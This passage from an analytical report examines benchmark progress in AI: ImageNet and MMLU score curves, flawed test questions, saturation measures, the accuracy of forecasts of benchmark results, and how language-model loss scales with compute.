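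The cleanest comparison uses the 28,685 pictures that show one category and have the same label in both sets. On these, EfficientNet-L2, the design behind the best score of late 2019, has an error of 4.0%, and EVA-02 has an error of 3.1%. At the earlier pace, top-1 error would have fallen by that proportion in about a year and a half. Progress therefore seems to have slowed even where the labels are sound, though the comparison omits CoCa and some other top models.

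### Smaller gains from more resources

Zhai and colleagues trained networks of many sizes, on up to three billion pictures, to find out how error depends on computation. Their results fit the formula

*E* = *a*(*C* + *d*)^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *E* is the error, *C* is the computation used in training and the other letters are constants. The constant *d* matters only for very small models. For larger ones the first term is a power law. The constant *c* is a floor that no amount of computation removes. The largest networks had begun to fall behind the straight line of a pure power law, so the floor was above zero. The formula can't show whether the floor comes from bad labels or from limits of this type of network.

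Further progress took far more training data. ViT-G/14 had about half the top-1 error of SENet-154, but it used roughly 2,500 times as many training images. A larger network was also not necessarily more accurate. OpenCodePapers lists an accuracy of 90.1% in 2023 for a network with 6.5 billion parameters, slightly below the 90.2% of Meta Pseudo Labels, which had 480 million.

Methods kept improving in ways the best score does not show. The Lion paper raised the record by only 0.1 points, but its method cut the computation needed to pretrain on a large image collection by up to a factor of five. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) reached 90.3% by choosing a network's depth and width more carefully, which also let small models match larger ones. In 2022, a network with 21 million parameters that had learned from a larger one scored 86.5%, about the same as FixResNeXt-101 had scored in 2019 with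 829 million parameters.

Gains were also larger on a harder version of the test, where scores were further from the ceiling. When Zhai and colleagues gave ViT-G/14 only ten labelled examples per category, it reached 84.9%, more than five points above ViT-H/14, the previous best. With the full training set, its lead over ViT-H/14 was 1.9 points.

### When did researchers move on?

The flattening began while interest in ImageNet was still high, so a loss of interest can't have started it. OpenCodePapers lists more than 50 results above 86% accuracy from 2022, after the curve had begun to level off, and ten from 2024, though the list may be less complete for later years.

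Attention has since shifted to other tests. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, ImageNet is one line in an overview chart that compares AI with people on 11 tests, and the section on understanding images and video covers two video tests instead. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks image-processing networks by how well a language model connected to them answers questions about pictures and writes captions. But Volkov and colleagues say that ImageNet top-1 accuracy is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition. Researchers use it to compare new designs of similar size, which they can do without paying to train a record-setting model.

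The change in priorities affects what recent scores mean. GPT-5.4 gets 72.5% on the old labels, less than SENet-154 got in 2017, even though the audit left out pictures with no valid category. But GPT-5.4 can answer open questions about a picture, which SENet-154 could not do. A curve of scores from the most heavily funded models would now show ImageNet accuracy falling.

### Can a flat curve show that ability is flat?

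A flat curve is good evidence about ability only if the test could have registered an improvement. ImageNet's official top-1 score could register one in 2015, but by 2021 it mostly could not, because a program would have gained a point or two whether it had become better at recognizing images or had learned more of the labellers' habits. The curve since then shows neither that machine vision stopped improving nor that it improved steadily, though results on the cleanest pictures suggest a real slowdown in this task.

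Rescoring the best model of each year since 2012 on corrected labels would show how much of the flattening was due to label errors. If error on the corrected labels kept falling at its pre-2017 pace, label errors would explain nearly all of the flattening. Experts who had not seen any model's predictions would have to supply the corrected labels, and the comparison would have to include private models such as CoCa.

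To test for diminishing returns, researchers could repeat Zhai and colleagues' experiment with those labels. A much lower error floor would mean that bad labels had caused most of the old one, while an unchanged floor would mean that the limit lies in the networks or the pictures themselves. The effect of neglect is the hardest to measure, because someone would have to spend a present-day training budget on a benchmark that few laboratories still care about. A large gain on the undisputed pictures would show that progress had stalled partly because laboratories had stopped trying.

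## What shape did the MMLU curve take, and why did it stop?

The best score on MMLU rose from just under 50% in 2020 to 86.4% in March 2023, then took another two years to reach 93.3%. The curve is roughly S-shaped. It stopped because models already answered most of the sound questions correctly and developers turned to harder tests. Whether progress slowed after early 2023 is less clear than the curve suggests, because that depends on the highest score possible on a test with flawed questions.

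### What the test asks

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because they wanted a test that models would not master quickly. Models had reached roughly human scores on two earlier language tests, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release. For MMLU, students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and about 14,000 of them are in the test set. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

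Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5% on MMLU. The usual figure for human experts, 89.8%, is an estimate, and nobody took the whole test to produce it. For questions drawn from real exams, Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the medical licensing exam. Elsewhere they made "an educated guess". The 89.8% figure therefore represents a panel of strong specialists, each answering questions in their own field.

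Some models were too weak for the test to measure. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in four sizes, and the three smaller ones, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. On easier language tests, the same four models improved more steadily with size. A curve that included the smaller models would therefore start flat, even though the models were getting better.

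### The record

| Released | Model | Score | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 43.9% | Five worked examples |
| May 2020 | UnifiedQA (Allen Institute for AI) | 48.9% | No examples, but training on other question sets |
| December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 60.0% | Five worked examples |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 67.6% | Five worked examples |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86.4% | Five worked examples |
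| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 86.7% | No examples, step-by-step reasoning |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 90.8% | No examples, step-by-step reasoning |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 91.8% | No examples, step-by-step reasoning |
| April 2025 | o3, high effort (OpenAI) | 93.3% | No examples, step-by-step reasoning |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, high effort (OpenAI) | 90.0% | Step-by-step reasoning |

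Hendrycks and colleagues measured the first two scores, and the models' developers published the rest. The scores from GPT-4 Turbo to o3 come from the results table in OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a collection of testing programs. The last score comes from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

OpenAI's MMLU scores for o1 conflict. The results table in its launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives 92.3% for o1-preview, the early version released that day, and 90.8% for o1, the stronger version still in development. OpenAI probably swapped the two numbers. Its later table gives 90.8% for o1-preview, and Thompson's *Special edition* (2024), a newsletter sent within hours of the launch, gives 92.3% for o1. If the numbers were swapped, o1 scored 92.3% in September and the version released in December scored 91.8%.

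In percentage points, MMLU scores rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They rose about 10 points a year between GPT-3 and Gopher, 21 a year between Gopher and GPT-4, and about 3 a year between GPT-4 and o3. The rise between Gopher and GPT-4 was much faster than forecasters had expected.

OpenAI stopped adding new models to its table in July 2025, and o3's 93.3% remains the highest MMLU score there. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a recent Chinese model, still cites MMLU.

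### How the method moves the score

Hendrycks and colleagues showed GPT-3 up to five solved questions from the same subject, then the new question, then the word "Answer:". They counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the model could not work through the question first. OpenAI's later tests gave no solved questions, let the model reason in writing and then took the letter from its reply. OpenAI had also trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering.

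Each of these choices can move a score by several points. Without worked examples, GPT-3 scored about 37.7%, six points lower than with them. UnifiedQA lost several points when Hendrycks and colleagues left out the marker for the end of the input. OpenAI ran gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort and got 85.9%, 88.0% and 90.0%. That 4.1-point spread is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4 and o1-preview.

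The widest disagreement comes from an outside evaluation, *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), which reports 66% for gpt-oss-120b, 24 points below OpenAI's best figure, and 69% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The paper treats the smaller model's lead as a challenge to the usual relation between size and performance. A problem with the prompts or with how the software read the answers seems more likely, because at every setting OpenAI got at least 80.4% from the smaller model and a higher score from the larger one.

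The curve therefore combines scores measured in different ways, and the main change of method comes just where the curve flattens. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with five worked examples and no written reasoning, while every later model in the table was allowed to reason. If reasoning helped, the true slowdown after GPT-4 was sharper than the record shows. But OpenAI's later table doesn't include the original GPT-4, and the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, scored only 84.7% with reasoning. It is hard to say how much the change of method distorts the curve, or even in which direction.

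### How many questions are flawed?

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all, and looked up the original source where they could find it. The researchers weighted each subject's error rate by its number of questions to get the overall estimate.

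| Fault | Share of questions |
| --- | --- |
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong official answer | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

The errors cluster in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 of those had the wrong official answer. Logical fallacies had 26 faulty questions, college chemistry 25, professional law 18 and human sexuality 17. Nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had none. Many faults came from copying the questions from their sources. In college chemistry, for example, part of a long question sometimes ended up as option A, which pushed out option D. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there. Many law questions are based on US law but don't specify the jurisdiction.

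The overall estimate depends heavily on law, which has 1,534 of the test's questions. The 18 faulty law questions in the sample account for about 30% of all the errors that Gema and colleagues estimate for the full test. Sampling error alone makes the 6.49% estimate uncertain by about one percentage point either way, and differences in annotators' judgement add more uncertainty. Three annotators who labelled the same questions agreed almost perfectly on formal logic but considerably less on virology and human sexuality.

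Gema and colleagues also report that removing the faulty questions reorders the models, but this part of their evidence is weaker. Their most striking case is Llama 3.1 405B, which ranked 16th in virology on the full set and first on the sound questions. The 16th-place ranking comes from a longer list of models than the first-place ranking, which covers only ten. Only 43 virology questions were sound, so a single question separates the models in first place from those in fifth. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score falls from 91% to 43% without the faulty questions. Removing 17 questions out of 100 can't lower a score that much, so something else must differ between the two sets of scores.

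### Did progress slow after GPT-4?

Log-odds are a fairer measure here than raw scores, but the scores first need a correction for guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. GPT-3's 43.9% corresponds to knowing 25% of the answers, and GPT-4's 86.4% to knowing 82%.

If the highest attainable score is *c* percent and the model scores *s* percent, the corrected log-odds are

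*L* = ln((*s* − 25)/(*c* − *s*)).

The numerator is the score's distance above guessing, and the denominator is its distance below the ceiling. For GPT-4 with a ceiling of 100%, this gives ln(61.4/13.6), or 1.51. GPT-3's value is −1.09, so log-odds rose by 2.60 in the 2.8 years between the two models, or 0.93 a year. The table repeats the calculation for other ceilings and uses 92.3% as o1's score in September 2024.

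| Ceiling | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | o1 | Yearly rise, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Yearly rise, GPT-4 to o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | −1.09 | 1.51 | 2.17 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 97% | −1.03 | 1.76 | 2.66 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 95% | −0.99 | 1.97 | 3.22 | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| 93.5% | −0.96 | 2.16 | 4.03 | 1.12 | 1.25 |

The pace halves after GPT-4 if the ceiling is 100%, but does not slow if the ceiling is 93.5%, the share of questions left after subtracting every one that Gema and colleagues judged faulty. Both rows use the same scores. The choice of ceiling hardly affects the earlier pace, because GPT-3 was so far below both. It matters a great deal for o1, which was 7.7 points below the higher ceiling but only 1.2 below the lower one.

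The 93.5% ceiling is only illustrative, since a model can score a point on a faulty question by guessing correctly, reading an unclear question as intended or matching a wrong official answer. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. They suggest that the models may have memorised the official answers. Similarly, the best networks on ImageNet scored higher than perfect image recognition would have.

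A more realistic ceiling for an honest test-taker is probably between 95% and 97%. Someone who knows every subject perfectly would still lose every question with a wrong official answer, and would get half of those with two correct options and a quarter of those with none. They would score 95.2% if they could only guess at the unclear questions and 97.3% if they always understood what the question's writer meant. With a ceiling in that range, the yearly rise in log-odds fell by roughly 20 to 40% after GPT-4, a milder slowdown than the raw curve suggests.

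Even this depends on single scores. If the September 2024 score is 90.8%, the later pace under a 93.5% ceiling is 0.69 a year instead of 1.25, a clear slowdown. If the calculation ends at o3 instead, the later pace is 1.8 a year, because o3's 93.3% is only 0.2 points below that ceiling. Near the ceiling, a change in the prompt could turn a slowdown into an acceleration. The starting point matters much less. Starting from UnifiedQA's 48.9%, dated to the test's publication in September 2020, gives almost the same earlier pace as starting from GPT-3.

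### Marcus and the flat year

In April 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus plotted the MMLU scores of successive OpenAI models in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He saw huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but almost no improvement from GPT-4 to the latest GPT-4 Turbo, 13 months later. Marcus was replying to Mollick, who had written that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study Mollick relied on had measured algorithmic progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach a given score.

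Marcus raised the main objection to his own argument, that gains must shrink near the top of the scale, and allowed that "maybe the real practical ceiling is 95%". His "gut sense" was that models had not reached the ceiling. To check, he turned to Connections, a word puzzle in *The New York Times* on which models still did badly. He again found a big improvement with GPT-4 and only a modest one with GPT-4 Turbo. He added that five to seven recent models were about as good as GPT-4 and none was clearly better.

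This was reasonable evidence that progress had been slow for a year. MMLU's ceiling can't explain the result on Connections, and it can't fully explain a gain of only 0.3 points on MMLU when later models gained another six or seven. But the plateau was a misleading sign of what would come next. In OpenAI's tests, which used the same general method for both models, the error rate fell from 13.3% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo to 6.7% for o3, released in April 2025. The error rate halved in one year, compared with about every 1.4 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On a plot of raw scores, that year's 6.6-point rise looks almost flat.

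Harder tests showed the change more clearly. Between the same two models, the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 49.3% to 83.4%. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. The corresponding gain on MMLU was about four points. Part of the difference arises because long reasoning helps more with mathematics than with recalling facts. But GPT-4o already scored 88% on MMLU, which left at most 12 points to gain.

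Marcus could reply that o1 and o3 came from a new technique, and that the older approach of training ever-larger models on more text was bringing diminishing returns. MMLU scores partly support this. GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI did not train to reason at length, scored 90.8% in February 2025, below the 91.8% that o1 had already reached. But GPT-4.5 scored four points higher than GPT-4 Turbo, so the older approach was still raising scores, though more slowly.

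### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for the same problem across 60 text benchmarks, including MMLU. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest that anyone has observed. To measure this, they compare the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. They first estimate how large a gap chance could produce on a test of *n* questions:

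*SE* = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*].

The saturation index is then

*S* = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/*SE*)²).

The index equals 1 when the five best models have the same score and approaches 0 as the gap between the first and fifth grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The formula gives an *SE* of 3.4 points. The one-point gap is small compared with this, so the index is 0.92.

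Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. A benchmark can have a high index even if models haven't mastered the task. LiveBench, whose makers update its questions regularly, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the best models have similar scores but a better one could still score higher.

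The count of 29 also depends on a debatable choice. The standard formula for sampling error divides by the number of questions, *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. This treats a 500-question test as if it had about 22 questions. When they used *n* instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92). The comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

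Akhtar and colleagues name age and test size as the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference is modest and not statistically significant by itself, but the effect of age is more consistent in a model that includes all the properties. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a larger test a lower index for the same gap.

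Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which is too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

The choice of formula matters a lot for MMLU. The five best models in OpenAI's table score between 90.3% and 93.3%. With about 14,000 questions, Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives an index of 0.49, which they class as moderate. If the formula used the number of questions instead of its square root, the index would be practically zero, because a 3-point gap is about nine times what sampling error would typically produce. By the usual statistical standard, MMLU could still distinguish between OpenAI's models in 2025. The meaning of the differences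 is less clear, because o3's error rate of 6.7% was about as large as the share of faulty questions.

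## How well did people predict MMLU and later benchmark scores?

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated how fast language models would improve on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasts for 2025 were better. Of the median forecasts for five benchmarks, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. All of this evidence comes from about a dozen tests, and many of the results depended on a few models.

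### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who works on machine learning, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best published score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their stated uncertainty as well as their central estimates. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark across all four years, or about $20 per person for each answer.

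| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying small pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

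The MMLU and MATH results both fell outside the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely. The MMLU forecast failed early. Gopher passed it in December 2021, four months into the contest, and Chinchilla then added more than seven points. (The contest recorded Chinchilla's score as 67.5%, a tenth of a point below DeepMind's figure.)

The 12.7% forecast for MATH was too low only because Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on the day of the deadline. Until then the best score was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast would have been too high. But the same forecasters' median for June 2025 was 52%, and Minerva nearly reached that level three years early.

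The contest's design may explain some of the error, because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter and the pay was too low to reward much research. Neither problem affected Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to predict MATH performance in 2026. Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's distribution, so the group had given only about a 25% chance to a higher score four years later.

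The best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had made a jump of similar size, from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. When the contest opened, researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, so a low best score was weak evidence of how hard the problems would prove to be.

The forecasters expected too little from language models, but on adversarial CIFAR-10 they expected slightly too much from defences against altered pictures. This suggests that they weren't simply pessimistic about AI.

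### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June, and he graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). His median forecast for MMLU was 82%. GPT-4 set the record at 86.4%, which was at his 66th percentile, meaning he had given a 66% chance to a lower score. On MATH his median was 73% and the result was 69.6%, at his 41st percentile. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave similar predictions and did slightly better.

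The Hypermind crowd could keep forecasting for another month and could read Steinhardt's published reasoning, but GPT-4's MMLU score still fell far outside the crowd's range. The crowd's median in July had been 72.5%, which Steinhardt had publicly called too low. The crowd did better on MATH, where its narrow range included the result.

Steinhardt made his forecasts partly by extending trends and partly by listing ways models could improve. He estimated that the record on MATH had been rising by 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85.1% by June 2023. He expected a slowdown after such a large jump and guessed that progress would be 60% as fast, which gave him a forecast of 71%.

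He also arrived at about 71% by listing possible improvements to MATH scores. Minerva answered each problem many times and took a majority vote, and he thought a better way of choosing among the attempts could easily add 8 points. More training on mathematics might add 5, and better prompts for step-by-step reasoning another 3 to 5. He also considered larger and better-trained models. He allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress, then moved his median up to 73%, closer to the Metaculus figure of 74%.

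For MMLU he relied more on the trend, which he estimated at 1.2 points a month. He took three quarters of that pace, or 10.8 points a year, and added it to a starting score of 74.2% to get 85%. No model had yet scored 74.2%, but he thought one could by combining Chinchilla's general knowledge with Minerva's strength in science and mathematics. His list of further improvements gave about 79%, and his median forecast fell between the two.

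Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. A version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics set the MATH record. He roughly estimated that using a larger and better-trained model added 11 points and training on written-out solutions added 8, while training less on mathematics than Minerva did subtracted 1. The total of 18 points is close to the actual gain of 19.3. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too, and that a new record-setting model can be worse than the previous one in some respects. On MMLU the gain came mainly from scale, as he had expected, though he had somewhat underestimated its effect.

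### Would a ruler have done as well?

Extending a line through two earlier scores would have matched Steinhardt's MMLU forecast. The table does this with GPT-3's score from May 2020 and Chinchilla's from March 2022, once in percentage points and once in log-odds corrected for guessing, with a ceiling of 100%.

| Forecast of MMLU for June 2023 | Score | Error in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change after Chinchilla | 67.6% | 18.8 too low |
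| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 72.5% | 13.9 too low |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 82% | 4.4 too low |
| Straight line in log-odds | 82.7% | 3.7 too low |
| Straight line in percentage points | 83.8% | 2.6 too low |

These lines were drawn with hindsight, and the same method fails on MATH. There, a straight line in log-odds gives about 88% for June 2023 and Steinhardt's line in percentage points gave 85.1%, both more than 15 points too high. MMLU's record had risen in several steps, with models from different developers, while MATH's had risen in one jump. Steinhardt's guess, based on judgement, that progress would slow to 60% of its earlier pace removed nearly all of the error.

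The choice of scale matters more for longer forecasts. The MMLU line in percentage points passes 100% in autumn 2024, while the log-odds line gives 95.2% for June 2025. In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for June 2025 was 93%, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 93.3% by June 2025. The median forecast for MATH on the same date was less accurate, at 88%.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and then revised their answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known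 by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

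Superforecasters and experts both gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance, and the superforecasters' probabilities were less than half the experts'. The experts may have given higher probabilities partly because they had already heard about Minerva's results. Steinhardt notes that in the tournament's early stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%.

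Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal but did not clearly beat the trend rule. However, most of the questions were not about AI, and many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. Assuming no change on MATH or MMLU would have produced very inaccurate forecasts.

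General caution about new technology can't explain why the forecasters underestimated AI, because they were far too optimistic about some climate technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

### The survey on 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress over the coming year. Epoch AI analysed the answers from the 421 participants. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. They were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

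The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
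| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench scores are not percentages. The code that a model starts with scores 0 and the human experts' baseline scores 1.

The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because two errors cancelled. The median of forecasts made before o3 appeared was about 30% below the final result, and the median of later forecasts was about 10% above it. The starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test, but the final result came from Epoch AI, which measured at most 18.7% for o3. Progress on a consistent test was therefore faster than the table suggests. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested some strong rivals. A higher score from one of them would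 have made the forecast too low.

On Cybench the median forecast was 20 points too low. Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, but Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the error. Some had stressed how hard the tasks were without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since hacking ability could bring unwelcome scrutiny.

Forecasters predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified that were too high. Some pointed out that companies were working hard to raise their scores on it, or that its tasks suited models trained to reason. Others argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve, and forecast a score near 90%. They misread the curve. If the ceiling is 90%, the curve is steepest halfway up, at 45%, and o3 had already scored well above that, so each further point should have become harder to gain.

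Flawed questions probably don't explain the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI puts the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%, and in its tests at least one model solved 87% of the problems, though no single model solved all of those. For OSWorld, the forecast and the result refer to somewhat different tests, because its makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages.

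About a third of the participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 70% of these ranges on Cybench and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, with the other benchmarks in between. Overall, the ranges were well calibrated, and much better than those of the Hypermind crowd in 2022. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher forecasts than the rest, but their accuracy was not significantly different.

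### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, helped organise another survey and announced it in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, and its forecasts cover the whole year, so final scoring must wait until the year ends.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. But the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

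Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of predictions with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts and Todd had underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

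*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts it at 70 to 90%. The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally, while a simple average over individual predictions was already 75%.

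### How many separate tests of forecasting are there?

These forecasts provide far fewer independent tests of prediction accuracy than there are forecasters. When 421 people predict the same five scores, one model's unexpected result can make most of them wrong together. Scores on the five benchmarks also tend to rise together, since a model that does well on one usually does well on the others.

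The earlier contests overlap even more, since MATH and MMLU appear in all of them and GPT-4 determined both results for 2023. Steinhardt warns that his own success rests on only two questions. The forecasts were not independent either, since he had adjusted one of his own forecasts towards Metaculus, and at least one participant in the 2022 tournament cited his blog as a reason not to underestimate progress.

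Experts in the tournament gave the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply, making the results about 65 times more probable under the experts' forecasts. But all four outcomes depended on better language models, so one mistaken belief about those models could have caused most of the superforecasters' errors. The evidence that experts forecast AI better may therefore be little stronger than the two- to fourfold ratio from a single question.

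## How does language-model loss fall, and does it fall exponentially?

Pretraining loss falls as a small power of training compute, towards a floor that no model can get below. The excess above that floor shrinks exponentially over time, but only while developers multiply their compute by a constant factor each year. At recent rates of compute growth, the excess would halve about every two and a half to three years. Loss has been easier to predict than exam scores, although some well-known forecasts based on small models were wrong.

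### What the loss measures

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these penalties is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats per token.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25. The penalties are 0.69, 2.30, 0.22 and 1.39, so the loss is 1.15 nats, or 1.66 bits with base-2 logarithms. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the loss in nats. Here it is 3.16, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time.

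A loss of zero would require certainty about every token, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that even a perfect predictor would have is called the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, which better or larger models can remove.

### Why there is no single historical curve

A language model's loss per token depends partly on how it splits text into tokens. Suppose another model splits the same four-token text into two longer tokens and gives the whole text the same probability as the first model did, 1%. Its loss is 2.30 nats per token and its perplexity is 10, although it predicted the text equally well. Dividing the total penalty by the text's length in bytes solves this problem. If the text is 20 bytes long, both models score 0.33 bits per byte.

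Bits per byte still depend on the text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, reports that the model scored 0.337 bits per byte on computer code, 0.833 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. A curve that switched from one text to another could rise or fall threefold without any change in the model.

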